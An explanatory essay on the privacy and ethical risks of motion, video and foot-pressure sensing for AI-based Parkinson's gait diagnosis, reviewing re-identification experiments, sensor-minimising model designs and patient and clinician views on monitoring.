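# Privacy and ethical risks of wearable and camera sensing for AI diagnosis, and the case for using fewer sensors

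## Body-motion, video and pressure sensing, and what it means to need fewer sensors

Parkinson's disease is a progressive disorder of the nervous system that slows movement and often changes how people walk. Doctors diagnose it by examining the patient for slowness together with stiffness or tremor. Hizeh, Chighri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Human-AI-Robot Collaboration and AI-Agent based Digital Twins* that no conclusive test exists for the early stages and that neurologists sometimes get the diagnosis wrong. This is one reason researchers build machine-learning models that use recordings of a person's walking to estimate whether they have the disease, how severe it is, or when a particular symptom occurs. Rao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 169 such studies in *A Survey of Artificial Intelligence in Gait-Based Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis*. The recordings came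 mostly from force sensors, motion sensors and cameras, used alone or together. Each kind of input data is called a modality.

The recordings are also personal data, and some include people other than the patient, so it matters how much a clinic has to record. That depends on what data the model needs.

### One patient, three devices

Ines, an invented 67-year-old patient, tells her neurologist that her feet sometimes feel glued to the floor when she turns. Doctors call this freezing of gait, a sudden, brief inability to step forward that is common in advanced Parkinson's disease. The neurologist suspects Parkinson's and sends her for a gait assessment.

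The first part of Ines's test copies the one in *A Public Data Set of Videos, Inertial Measurement Unit, and Clinical Scales* (De Souza, Miao and colleagues, 2022), which describes recordings of 35 people with Parkinson's disease made in São Paulo. She turns a full circle to the right, then one to the left, and repeats this at her own pace for two minutes. A small inertial sensor (IMU) on the lower part of her more affected leg records acceleration and rotation, along three axes each, 128 times a second. Two minutes give 15,360 rows of six numbers, with no images or sound.

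Ordinary stepping puts most of the motion signal's power between 0.5 and 3 cycles per second, while a freezing leg trembles at 3 to 8. De Souza and colleagues squared the power in the fast band and divided it by the power in the slow band, so a higher ratio indicates worse freezing. In their patients, the ratio rose with the total time spent frozen (a rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order). A neural network can instead learn its own features from the raw signal.

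A camera filming the same two minutes at 30 frames a second records 3,600 frames. The São Paulo team filmed only the lower limbs. Software then locates the joints in each frame to produce a skeleton sequence, a record of joint positions over time. *ACESO* (Singh and Biswas, 2026), a freezing detector built on the São Paulo recordings, keeps seven numbers for each joint in each frame: two for position, two for velocity, two for acceleration, and a confidence score for the joint's detection. Whole-body video provides more to measure. *Assessment of change in drug-induced parkinsonism in daily-life gait* (Filtjens, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) reduces each walk to 72 features, including walking speed, arm swing and elbow bend.

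The skeleton comes from video, though, so a video file exists at some point. It shows Ines's legs and clothes and the room around her. It may also show the researcher, who stands close by in the São Paulo protocol in case the patient loses balance.

For the last part of the test, Ines walks up and down a pressure walkway. The one used with 185 volunteers in *WearGait-PD* (Anderson, Eguren and colleagues, 2026) is 16 feet long and 2 feet wide. It has more than 18,000 half-inch cells, which record where each foot lands and how the pressure spreads under it 100 times a second. Software assigns each footfall to the left or right foot and summarises the results. *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, 2026) used 159 such summaries as inputs to a classifier, covering step length, timing, pressure, asymmetry and variability.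 Pressure-sensing insoles take similar measurements inside the shoe. Of the three devices, the walkway is the least likely to record bystanders, because they would have to step on it.

The usual reason for combining body-motion, video and pressure sensing is that they complement one another. According to *A Dual-Task Gait Fusion Framework for Classifying Parkinson’s Disease Severity*, inertial signals reflect limb swing, posture and rhythm, while plantar pressure (the pressure under the foot) describes how the foot takes load and how stable the gait is. But the devices also overlap, and without some overlap nobody could seriously propose leaving one out. *Concurrent Validity of Zeno Instrumented Walkway and Video-Based Gait Features* compared ordinary colour video with a pressure walkway in 25 adults with Parkinson's disease. The two sources' measurements of step count, cadence and step width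 had moderate to strong correlations, though the automatic step detector had trouble with short steps, which are typical of Parkinson's disease.

### From two minutes to several weeks

A clinic test covers only a short period, and patients usually come in only every six to nine months, according to Hizeh and colleagues. *Continuous home monitoring of Parkinson’s disease using inertial sensors*, a review of 24 studies, gives further reasons to record at home: people walk better when a clinician is watching, and freezing and fluctuations in medication's effects take long observation to catch. The São Paulo data also show that a test can miss freezing, since 36% of participants did not freeze during the test even though all of them suffered from freezing.

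So there is a good medical reason to record people for longer and where they live. *A multimodal dataset of real world mobility activities in Parkinson's disease* (Morgan, Tonkin and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 people with Parkinson's disease who each spent five days in a furnished house with a companion, usually a spouse. Wall cameras in the hallway, kitchen, living room and dining room ran for one to three hours a day on the first four days, at times agreed beforehand, and collected 85 hours of video. Both members of each pair wore accelerometers on both wrists throughout. The companions, who served as the healthy comparison group, gave their own consent after a separate conversation with the researchers. In Ines's own kitchen, the same cameras would film her husband and the plumber without that conversation or their consent.

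Recording on a ward can go on for months. Filtjens and colleagues used ceiling-mounted hallway cameras to follow 61 residents of two dementia-care facilities in Toronto, for a median of 32 days at one and 195.5 days at the other. A tag in each resident's clothing started the recording whenever the resident walked through, but the camera could also record anyone else in the hallway. Substitute decision-makers signed the consent forms, and the residents themselves assented. The researchers then reviewed all the recordings by hand and kept only uninterrupted straight walking. They cut out social interactions, but only after the camera had recorded them and someone had watched them. They write that software could do this filtering in routine use.

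Body-worn motion sensors can reveal information about people other than the wearer, even though they don't film anyone. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* notes that continuous data on one person's sleep and daily activity can give physicians intimate knowledge of a partner who never agreed to share it. Body-worn cameras record bystanders directly. Under the study protocol in *Generation of a Free-Living Ground-Truth Validation Dataset for Wearable Measures*, bystanders are not asked for written consent, and participants are responsible for getting verbal permission from family, cohabitants and managers at work.

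### Four points of exposure

Patients' data can be misused at more than one stage, and removing a sensor at one stage may leave the risk at the others unchanged.

*Collection for training* comes first, because a model must be trained on other people's gait data before it can assess Ines. In *GaitFM*, Cai and Hong (2026) pretrained a single gait model on data from about 4,000 participants in seven datasets.

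*Collection at inference* means collecting data from Ines herself so that the finished model can be run on it to get a result. If the clinic adopts the model, it repeats this collection with every patient, so small differences in the data the model requires add up.

*Storage* covers what the clinic or laboratory keeps, in what form, and who can access it. The only data Morgan and colleagues released openly were slightly distorted skeletons. They kept the wrist accelerometry and the exact skeletons for researchers who apply, because other studies had shown accelerometry to be re-identifiable, meaning that someone can link a nameless record back to the person who produced it. Their decision suggests that a wrist sensor isn't harmless just because it records no video. The São Paulo team put the leg videos and sensor files in a public repository, together with up to 61 items on each patient,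 including age, weight, medication dose, and scores for anxiety, depression and cognition. Their participants had consented in writing to the publication of potentially identifiable images or data.

*Reuse*, or secondary use, means using data for something other than their original purpose. The São Paulo recordings were released in February 2022 as a resource for freezing-detection algorithms. In 2026 Singh and Biswas used them to train ACESO, and as part of this they gave a commercial large language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the movement measurements of whole sessions so that it could describe each second in words. They sent no video, and the purpose was still freezing detection, but no consent form from before 2022 could have described that step. Foot-pressure recordings have also been reused. *Deep Learning-Based Parkinson’s Disease Classification Using RGB Plantar Pressure Gait Images*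 takes a long-public database of two-minute walks, recorded with eight force sensors under each foot, and turns the signals into colour pictures for image classifiers.

A freezing detector that takes in only shank motion can still depend on a camera for its training labels. In both the São Paulo and the WearGait-PD data, experts labelled the freezing episodes by watching video. Anderson and colleagues cropped the faces out before the labelling, and De Souza and colleagues copied the labelled times into the sensor files afterward.

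### Four designs

When developers say that a model needs fewer sensors, they can mean quite different things.

A *model that needs every sensor* works properly only with data from all three of Ines's devices. If she refuses the camera, she gets either no result or an unreliable one.

An *any-subset model* gives a result from whichever of its sensors are available. Cai and Hong achieve this by giving GaitFM random selections of body locations and sensor types during the last round of training, so the finished model accepts changing combinations without retraining. GaitFM can work without a wrist sensor or a gyroscope, but because all its inputs are inertial, it cannot swap a camera for a walkway. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the wider family of such methods, some of which use the available modalities to generate an artificial version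 of the missing one. Such a method could estimate a patient's footfalls even if she had declined the walkway for privacy reasons, and she might not expect this.

A *training-only sensor* supplies data that a model learns from but does not need at inference. In ACESO, for example, the network that takes in skeletons also learns during training to imitate two other networks, one for shank motion and one for clinical text (cross-modal distillation). At inference it uses only video. Similarly, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Estimation of Ground Reaction Forces in Parkinsonian Gait*, trained networks on 61 patients and 65 healthy people to estimate the forces under the foot from inertial sensors. They started with 13 sensors, but the estimates were still robust with two. The force-measuring equipment is needed only for training, so new patients can do without it.

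Finally, Singh and Biswas trained a *model built on one sensor from the start* for comparison. It used the same skeleton network but was not trained to imitate the other two networks.

| Design | What training participants provide | What Ines provides |
|---|---|---|
| Needs every sensor | All modalities | All modalities |
| Any-subset | All modalities, though not always from the same person | Whatever she and the clinic leave switched on |
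| Training-only sensor | All modalities | Only those used at inference |
| One sensor from the start | One modality, plus whatever the labelling requires | The same one |

The last three designs could look identical at Ines's appointment, with only one device running, but they differ in how much recording the people in the training data undergo. The extra recording may be necessary, because a model trained with one sensor may not work as well. In *ActivityNarrated* (2026), a model trained with sensors at 15 body positions and then used with only a few of them did substantially better than a model trained on those few alone. The task was describing everyday activities, so the result may not carry over to diagnosis. If it does, recording future patients with fewer sensors would mean recording volunteers with more.

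Software that can cope with a missing sensor protects patients' privacy only if someone switches the sensor off. If a clinic buys an any-subset model but leaves the camera running, the model may ignore the video, but staff can still store it, copy it, lose it or pass it on. Wu and colleagues list sensor faults, cost, privacy concerns and data loss among the reasons a modality goes missing. When the reason is a fault, the clinic will repair the sensor and continue recording, so most of the engineering in this field could succeed completely without reducing how much any patient is recorded.

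Which sensor is removed also matters. Singh and Biswas wanted to spare patients the cost and trouble of wearing a device, so ACESO drops the wearable and keeps the camera. That aim is sensible, but patients who worry about being filmed would need the camera removed instead.

### Four measures

Two measures describe how well a system identifies people. Rank-1 accuracy is how often its first guess among a set of enrolled people is right. If 50 people are enrolled and the system names the right one for 80 out of 100 unlabelled walks, its rank-1 accuracy is 80%, compared with 2% for random guessing. The equal error rate measures how well the system decides whether two recordings come from the same person. A stricter setting misses more true matches, and a laxer one accepts more false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally likely. If the system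 wrongly rejects 6 of 100 true pairs and wrongly accepts 6 of 100 false pairs at that setting, the rate is 6%. A lower rate means the system is better at matching recordings to people, which makes it harder to stay anonymous.

The other two measures describe diagnosis. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of true cases detected and the share of non-cases correctly cleared. Suppose 10 of 100 stretches of recording contain a freeze. A model that never raises an alarm is right 90 times out of 100, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%, the average of 0% and 100%. A model that catches 8 of the 10 freezes and clears 63 of the other 90 stretches scores 75%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Four patients and five healthy people make 20 patient-healthy pairs, and if the patient scores higher in 17 of them, the ROC-AUC is 0.85. Random guessing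 gives 0.5. Unlike ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy depends on the threshold chosen for raising an alarm.

A high ROC-AUC can mislead. Sifat and colleagues used walkway data from 133 WearGait-PD participants to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from those without it, and got a ROC-AUC of 0.882. Predicting the diagnosis from the recording site alone, with no gait data, gave 0.955. One of the three sites had contributed only patients and another only controls, so a model could score well by detecting traces of the site. At the one site with both groups, which had 35 people, the gait model's ROC-AUC was 0.668, and the uncertainty was wide enough to include chance. It therefore makes sense to check whether a model's accuracy reflects gait rather than site before estimating how much accuracy a clinic would lose by dropping a sensor.

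### The argument for fewer sensors

The case for models that do not depend on every sensor rests on three premises:

1. Body-motion, video and pressure sensing carries serious risks for patients and for the people around them.
2. Using fewer sensors would reduce those risks.
3. The resulting loss in diagnosis is acceptable.

If all three hold, clinics should prefer such models and switch off any sensors the diagnosis doesn't need. Data minimisation, the legal rule that an organisation may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, supports the same conclusion. The premises can fail separately. Someone may accept that the risks are serious and still doubt the second premise, because if the motion of Ines's shank is enough to identify her, turning off the camera protects her husband's privacy more than hers. The third premise depends on what the model is for, since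 missing a freeze in a monthly summary is a much smaller error than missing a diagnosis.

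## Attack experiments on what movement, video and pressure data reveal

The risk of keeping a recording of Ines's walk depends partly on whether someone could identify her from it after her name is removed. Researchers test this by simulating an attack. They take recordings labelled by person, hide some of the labels, and count how often a model restores the right one. The score means little without knowing how many people the model had to choose among, how much data it had on each, and what the attacker already had. In nearly all these experiments, the attacker starts with a reference recording, which is a named sample of the target's movement.

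### Wrist motion

A much-quoted figure of 96% for wrist sensors comes from *WristPrint* (Saleheen, Ullah and colleagues, 2021), which used recordings from 353 employees in many lines of work who wore a wrist sensor at least eight hours a day for ten weeks. The imagined attacker is an employer or insurer that has a named recording from a fitness programme and a research database without names. The attacker wants to know whether this person is in the database and, if so, which record is theirs. The database held 226 of the employees, and the model was supposed to reject the other 127 as outsiders.

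The model cuts a recording into 20-second pieces. For each piece, a neural network estimates the probability that it came from each person in the database. The model then averages each person's probabilities over all the pieces and selects the person with the highest average, or outputs "not present" if that average is too low.

Vigorous movement identifies people best. Six minutes of exercise carried about the same risk of identification as 40 minutes of walking, while eight hours of sitting or standing still matched only 30 minutes of walking. Saleheen and colleagues used these equivalences to convert a typical ten-hour day into 150 minutes of walking, which gave the 96% figure.

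But 96% isn't the chance that the attacker finds a given person. It is a weighted average of two rates: the share of insiders whom the model matches to the right record, and the share of outsiders whom it correctly rejects. With 64% of the employees in the database, the formula is

risk = 0.64 × (insiders matched) + 0.36 × (outsiders rejected).

A program that always answered "not present" would score 36%, or 99% if only one named person in a hundred were in the database. The separate rates for insiders and outsiders are more informative, and they still indicate a privacy risk for the employees. Given 60 minutes of walking, the model matched 94% of insiders and wrongly matched only 1.75% of outsiders. Its rate of wrong matches was similarly low, between 1% and 2.3%, on test recordings from an unrelated toothbrushing study with 25 participants.

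Citations of the result tend to omit this detail. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) describes WristPrint as re-identifying individuals "with 96% accuracy" from a single day of data, although Kumar also co-wrote the WristPrint paper.

In *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*, Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) tried to tell about 15,000 people apart by how they walk, a much harder task. These people had taken part in NHANES, a US national health survey, and had worn a wrist sensor at home for a week with enough walking for software to detect. The researchers used just three minutes of walking per person. For each second, their program plots each acceleration reading against the readings 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45 seconds earlier, divides each of the three plots into 144 squares, and counts the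 points in each square. The resulting 432 counts describe the rhythm and force of the person's steps. A separate model for each participant is trained to distinguish that person's seconds of walking from everyone else's.

The results depend heavily on whether the reference and test data come from the same days. When Koffman and colleagues drew both at random from the whole week, the right person was in the top 1% of the model's guesses 96% of the time. With 13,367 people, the top 1% is about 134 candidates, and the best accuracy for the first guess alone was 41%. The random split could also put neighbouring seconds of one walk in both the reference and test data, so the model may have relied as much on details of that walk as on the person's general gait.

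When the test data came from a later day, the right person ranked in the top 1% only 32% of the time, and the best rank-1 accuracy among 10,770 people was 5.2%. Koffman and colleagues attribute the drop to walking, which changes with mood, fatigue and sensor position. At 5.2%, an attacker would usually fail to identify a particular person, but would still succeed more than 500 times as often as by random guessing.

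Longer recordings help the attacker a lot. With 30 minutes of walking per person instead of three, different-day rank-1 accuracy rose from 28% to 59% in groups of 100, and was 27% among 1,541 people. The home monitoring described earlier would supply that much walking within days. The attack wouldn't need a large budget either. Koffman and colleagues estimate that, once software has found the walking in the recordings, an ordinary computer could run the three-minute version on 15,000 people in 21 hours. Their own interest is medical, because if each person has a stable walking "fingerprint" that an attacker could exploit, a change in it might also warn a doctor of disease or a coming fall.

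An older experiment on the same survey, *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets* (Na, Yang and colleagues, 2018), used data from 2003 to 2006, when participants wore the monitor on the hip. Each person's activity was totalled in 20-minute blocks. A model trained on Monday to Wednesday matched Thursday and Friday to the right record for 94.9% of 4,720 adults. However, the model also had each person's age, sex, education, income, ethnicity and country of birth. Those six demographic facts alone identified 81.2% of the adults, while activity alone identified about 6%.

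In the same experiment, replacing the 20-minute blocks with daily totals cut the success rate from about 6% to 0.23% when the attack used activity data alone. With demographics included, the rate fell only from 94.9% to 87.0%. That smaller drop was mostly due to the demographics, so it is not good evidence that coarser activity data offer little protection.

### Foot pressure

Ines would leave far less data on a pressure walkway than on a wristband, but each step would be recorded in detail. In *On the Learnability of Footwear Robustness*, Larracy and Scheme (2026) used recordings of 150 people on a walkway with four sensors per square centimetre. They trained a network on 100 people and tested it on the other 50, rotating the groups so that everyone was in the test group once. The attacker had five barefoot strides per person for reference, or about ten seconds of walking. The network then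 had to identify each person from a single new stride.

When the new stride was also barefoot, rank-1 accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 2% for guessing. Accuracy was 85.0% in a standard sneaker that the researchers supplied and 67.4% in people's own shoes, where the equal error rate was 8.7%. None of these people were in the network's training data, so an attacker wouldn't need to build a new model for each victim.

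Recognition rates varied widely between people. When the 150 participants wore their own shoes, 31 were recognised more than 90% of the time and seven less than 25% of the time. People with unusually large feet were easy to identify, as were those in minimalist shoes, which barely alter the step. Oversized boots could make one person's foot look as long as a stranger's that was actually two centimetres longer. A clinic that tests people barefoot, for good clinical reasons, would be collecting the most identifiable form of this data.

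These numbers will probably rise. Accuracy was still increasing when Larracy and Scheme had used all their training data, and adding five other gait datasets, some recorded with quite different equipment, raised it further. One of the two most useful additions contained only barefoot walking. So the footstep recordings that volunteers give to research can make people who never took part slightly easier to identify, even if they wear shoes that no volunteer wore.

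However, everyone in this collection came for a single session. Larracy, Phinyomark and colleagues (2025) add in *A dataset of high-resolution plantar pressures for gait analysis across varying footwear* that all of them could walk unaided and none reported a neurological condition such as Parkinson's disease. The wrist results suggest that accuracy would fall somewhat on a later day. Larracy and Scheme cite a test by Duncanson and colleagues, who recorded 193 people on force plates in two sessions. When people had changed their shoes, rank-1 accuracy ranged from 68.3% to 83.2% across five networks, so footsteps can still identify people on a different day.

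### Video and skeletons

A neighbour can identify Ines from a video that shows her face, and software can identify people on a larger scale. Koffman and colleagues compare their results with a 2015 face-recognition benchmark that reported about 75% accuracy with a million other people in the pool. No experiment with wrist or pressure data has come close to that accuracy in a pool that large.

Removing the face from a video still leaves the person's walk, which gait-recognition systems can use to identify them. These systems usually reduce the video to a moving silhouette, a skeleton sequence, or both. *SkeletonGait* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) combined the two and reached a rank-1 accuracy of over 85% on GREW, a large benchmark of people filmed by hundreds of cameras in public places. This result is a serious concern for hallway cameras like the ones in the Toronto care homes. It applies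 less directly to the São Paulo videos, which show only the lower limbs and so leave out arm swing, posture and most of the silhouette.

The largest test of bare position data comes from virtual reality, where a headset and two hand controllers track three points on the body, far fewer than a skeleton sequence usually has. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model on five minutes of movement from each of 55,541 users. The model identified the right user 94.33% of the time from another 100 seconds of movement, and 73.20% of the time from ten seconds.

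This result seems hard to reconcile with Koffman's 5.2% among a fifth as many people. The difference is probably due in part to body size, which position data contain. A headset records how high the head is and how far the arms reach, and these barely change from day to day, whereas an accelerometer registers only changes in speed and direction. The players were also all playing the same game, which makes them easier to compare than people going about their lives. Patients walking down a corridor fall somewhere in between. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a skeleton is anonymous because it has no face, and Morgan and colleagues were right to require an application for access to their exact skeletons.

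| Experiment | People to choose among | Attacker's reference | New data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saleheen and colleagues, wrist | 226, plus outsiders | Weeks of wear | 60 minutes of walking | 94% of insiders matched |
| Koffman and colleagues, wrist, mixed days | 13,367 | 135 seconds | 45 seconds | 41% rank-1 |
| Koffman and colleagues, wrist, different days | 10,770 | 135 seconds | 45 seconds | 5.2% rank-1 |
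| Na and colleagues, hip, activity only | 4,720 | Three days of totals | Two days of totals | About 6% rank-1 |
| Larracy and Scheme, barefoot to own shoes | 50 | Five strides | One stride | 67.4% rank-1 |
| Nair and colleagues, head and hands | 55,541 | Five minutes | 100 seconds | 94.33% rank-1 |

### From 50 people to 10,000

Values in the table's second column vary a thousandfold, so the last column can't be used to rank the sensors, as Larracy and Scheme's equal error rate illustrates.

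Suppose an attacker has five barefoot strides labeled with Ines's name and a file of 10,001 unnamed strides in ordinary shoes, one of which is hers. At the setting where the false-match and missed-match rates are both 8.7%, the model wrongly accepts about 870 of the 10,000 strangers and has a 91.3% chance of accepting Ines. A record picked at random from the resulting list of about 871 has roughly a one in 950 chance of being hers.

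A stricter setting shortens the list but may leave Ines off it. *The 2nd International StepUP Competition for Biometric Footstep Recognition* (Larracy, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to build the best footstep matcher, for which 26 teams registered. The winner's equal error rate was 8.00% on 30 people who were not in the public data. With false matches held to 1%, the best system missed 42.88% of the true ones. In the example, that setting would produce about 100 false matches and about a 57% chance that Ines is on the list.

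To get from 870 names to one, the attacker needs information from another source. As an invented example, suppose half of the strangers are men, one in ten of the women is within a few years of Ines's age, and one in twenty of those attended the same clinic in the same month. If these facts were unrelated to how people walk, they would cut the list to 435, then 44, then two. In practice, sex would remove fewer than half, because the strangers a model confuses with Ines tend to have feet about her size, so most will be women. Age and weight should narrow the list more, because the systems in the competition confused people up to 48 years apart in age, and one pair who differed by more than 20 kilograms.

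The same effect appears in Na and colleagues' data from a real population, where activity alone identified about 6% of adults, and activity with age and sex identified 32%. Publishing age, weight and medication dose next to each patient's sensor file, as the São Paulo team did, therefore makes patients easier to identify. Morgan and colleagues gave demographic details and clinical scores only as ranges, so more people share the same values.

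More footsteps would also narrow the list, but a stranger who resembles Ines on one step will probably resemble her on the next, especially in the same shoes. The attacker therefore can't square the 8.7% to account for a second stride and expect only 76 false matches.

Rank-1 accuracy also falls as the group grows, because the right person has to outscore everyone else. With their basic model and mixed days, Koffman and colleagues measured 78% in groups of 100, 50% in groups of 500, 37% in groups of 1,000, and 9.7% among all 13,367 people. Applying the 78% figure to a city would therefore badly overstate the risk. However, the model's ability to narrow the list of candidates hardly changed with group size. In the full group, the right person was still in the top 1% of guesses 68% of the time.

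If every stranger had an equal chance of outscoring the right person, 78% accuracy in a group of 100 would imply a chance of about 0.25% per stranger, and the right person would almost never come first among 13,367 people. In fact, the right person came first 9.7% of the time, most likely because some people walk so distinctively that a crowd doesn't hide them, much like the 31 people who could be identified by their footsteps in almost any shoes. Ines can't tell much from an average accuracy about whether she is one of them.

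Results from groups of 50 or 100 people are sometimes the right ones to look at. The São Paulo collection, for example, has 35 patients. If Ines had taken part and her employer knew it, the employer would only need to pick her out of those 35.

### What the signals disclose besides identity

An attacker who already knows whose recording it is may want to learn something from it, and so may a company that collected the data legally.

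In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Sensori on wrist-movement recordings from 91,037 people in Britain and China. They tested it on another 31,603 people, some of them in the United States. Sensori turns a whole day of movement into 768 numbers, from which simpler models can estimate other things. The team tested disease prediction on British participants whose data they had kept out of the first stage of training. They checked whether adding movement data improved predictions based on age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity, smoking and drinking.

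Movement data significantly improved the prediction of 52 of 102 conditions that people already had, but brought no significant gain for the other 50. The typical improvement in ROC-AUC was 0.060, and the largest was 0.242. Movement data also improved the prediction of future illness for 26 of 87 conditions. The gains were largest for neurological and psychiatric disorders, which are among the diagnoses that people have most reason to keep private. However, a higher ROC-AUC doesn't mean that someone can diagnose a person from their wrist movements.

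Personal characteristics were much easier to predict. A simple model using the same 768 numbers distinguished men from women with a ROC-AUC of 0.996 in the British data and at least 0.969 in the other groups. Its age estimates had a correlation of 0.837 with true age in the British data. Smoking was also fairly predictable, with a ROC-AUC between 0.833 and 0.913 when the model also used age, sex and body mass index. Patients who agree to wear a sensor for freezing of gait probably don't expect it to reveal whether they smoke.

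An attack's success depends heavily on how much of the signal is kept. When Wang and colleagues replaced the full recording with only the average and spread of its acceleration, the ROC-AUC for predicting sex fell to between 0.536 and 0.635, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Sensori's results are also relevant to identification. The model's vectors for two days from the same person had a typical similarity of 0.941, compared with 0.614 for days from two different people, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The researchers trained the model to bring a person's days together, which explains some of the gap, but the gap also appeared for people outside the training data. These similarity scores aren't identification rates, but they suggest that wrist data collected across days could identify people at a higher rate than Koffman's 5.2%, which came from three minutes of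 walking and a fairly simple model.

Researchers have also used sensor data to infer what a person is doing. In *Idiobionics*, Darfoor, Pilarski and Kacsmar (2026) studied robotic arm prostheses, which contain motion sensors so that they can respond to their users. They strapped a sensor to the forearms of 12 volunteers, who walked, jogged in place, sat and stood, doing each activity for 30 seconds. They adapted a publicly available model using data from 11 volunteers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until every volunteer had been the test case. The model identified the correct activity 83% of the time on average, with results for individual volunteers ranging from 57% to 96%. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

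The attack is modest. The volunteers reported no physical limitations, so the sensor only stood in for a prosthesis, and telling walking from sitting reveals far less than reconstructing someone's day would. Darfoor and colleagues worry that burglars could learn a user's routine or that insurers could raise premiums, but the experiment tests neither. Their better argument is that a person who depends on a custom-made arm costing $100,000 can't easily stop wearing it, as someone who distrusts a smartwatch can. A patient whose treatment relies on a sensor may be in a similar position.

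A trained model can also leak information about the people whose data it was trained on. In *membership inference*, an attacker who has someone's recording tries to find out whether it was in the training data. The usual method uses the model's confidence, which tends to be higher for examples it was trained on. For a diagnostic model, the answer could itself be sensitive. Everyone in the São Paulo data has Parkinson's disease, so learning that someone's recording was used to train a model on that data alone would reveal their diagnosis. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on encoders (networks that turn a raw signal into a short list of numbers) trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. This is the closest evidence for gait models. The attacks could plausibly work on them too, but we can't assume the same success rates, because leakage depends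 on the size of the training set and how closely the model has fitted it.

### Whether combining sensors makes identification easier

The argument for fewer sensors often assumes that a patient recorded by three devices is easier to identify than one recorded by a single device. This is probably true, because an attacker with three recordings can ignore the two least useful ones, so adding a sensor can't make identification harder. How much easier it becomes when body motion, video and foot pressure are combined is still an assumption.

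The best measured gains in identification accuracy come from combining different descriptions of the same recording. Larracy and Scheme's network has one part for the shape of the footprint and another for the timing of the step. With people in their own shoes, shape alone gave a rank-1 accuracy of 44.1%, timing alone 48.6%, and the two together 67.4%. Both descriptions come from one walkway, and the silhouettes and skeletons in *SkeletonGait* come from the same camera, so a clinic would not undo either gain by removing a second device.

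Researchers have mostly predicted, rather than measured, how much combining separate sensors helps an attacker. Saleheen and colleagues' wristbands also contained a gyroscope and a pulse sensor. They write that adding these signals could reduce the amount of data an attacker needs, but left testing this to future work. Alam (2021) designed a network to identify people from several wearable signals at once, reasoning that a person's breathing during a particular activity is a unique signature. Neither study settles the question for a gait clinic. A proper test would record the same patients with all three devices on two different days, then run the attack with each device alone and with every combination.

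Until someone does that, it is safest to judge the privacy risk of a set of sensors by the most identifying one. If Ines's file contains a video of her face, deleting the video does a great deal for her anonymity, while deleting only the shank recording does almost nothing. Even with the video gone, an attacker with a good reference recording and a short list of candidates may still be able to identify her from the shank recording.

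### What laboratory attacks cannot show

Researchers running an experiment already have the reference recording, but a real attacker has to get one. Accuracy figures don't reflect how much harder this is for some sensors than for others. Employers and insurers that run fitness programmes may have months of named wrist data, and almost anyone can find a named photo or video of a person. Hardly anyone has a named recording of a person's barefoot steps, except clinics and laboratories that already know who the person is. Foot pressure may therefore be a smaller practical risk than its 96.5% accuracy suggests, at least until pressure-sensing floors spread to offices and airports, the use Larracy and Scheme have in mind.

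Researchers also have the correct answers to check their guesses against. On data from a later day, the first guess from Koffman's best model was right for about one person in twenty, and an attacker would have no answers to show which guesses were right. An attacker usually won't know whether the target is in the data either. Saleheen and colleagues included that uncertainty in their test, but Koffman's test used only people known to be in the data. Na and colleagues found that their attack still worked when a fifth of the records in each dataset had no match in the other, but they expected accuracy to fall substantially as that share grew.

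Even a correct match in these studies only links one coded record to another from the same study. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, a review of such risks, calls the fitness-tracker results "pseudo-reidentification". Both records also come from the same equipment. Every employee in WristPrint wore one device throughout, and nobody tested whether a model trained on a research sensor would recognise the same person from a commercial watch.

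The experiments may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Such a person could collect more than three minutes of walking, use a newer model than the published ones, and add facts from social media that a research ethics board would not let a scientist look up. The experiments therefore give neither an upper nor a lower limit on an attacker's abilities. Nebeker and colleagues call the ability to identify people from routine movement "a current reality". That is a fair description of what the technology can do, but the experiments don't measure how often anyone tries to use it against patients.

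This evidence includes few patients. The wrist studies used office workers and a cross-section of the US population, and the footstep study used people without neurological disease. Parkinson's disease might make Ines easier to pick out of a general crowd, where a shuffling, asymmetric walk is unusual. Her shuffle would not set her apart in a database containing only people with the disease. Parkinson's might also make her harder to match from one visit to the next, because her walking changes as her medication takes effect and wears off.

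## Surveys and interviews with patients, clinicians and the public

Researchers have to ask people like Ines whether they would mind being recorded, because attack experiments can only estimate how easily someone could pick them out of a database. They also have to ask whether people would rather have a camera in the room or a strap on the leg. The answers depend a good deal on who is asked and whether they have lived with the device.

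### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Some of the strongest objections come from mental health care. *Video-Algorithmic Patient Monitoring in Mental Health Inpatient Settings* describes a three-hour online workshop that Gooding, Kennedy and colleagues held in December 2021 with 16 people in Australia. Three had been mental health patients, seven were nurses or nurse academics, two managed hospital services, two sold monitoring technology, and two were academics in law and public health. The participants discussed hospital bedrooms fitted with cameras or other sensors, where software estimates a patient's pulse, breathing and movement from a distance.

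The managers and vendors mostly talked about safety. One manager worried about patients who die at night, from suicide or because their breathing fails. The patients talked about privacy, coercion and stigma. One said she would try to smash the camera with a chair, and that watching the bedroom would only move self-harm to the toilet. Several nurses hated waking people with a torch and hoped a sensor would let patients sleep, while others feared that staff would stop checking in person. One patient asked why staff couldn't just stop shining lights in people's eyes instead of using a sensor. One participant with nursing training had learned to point the torch at the ceiling.

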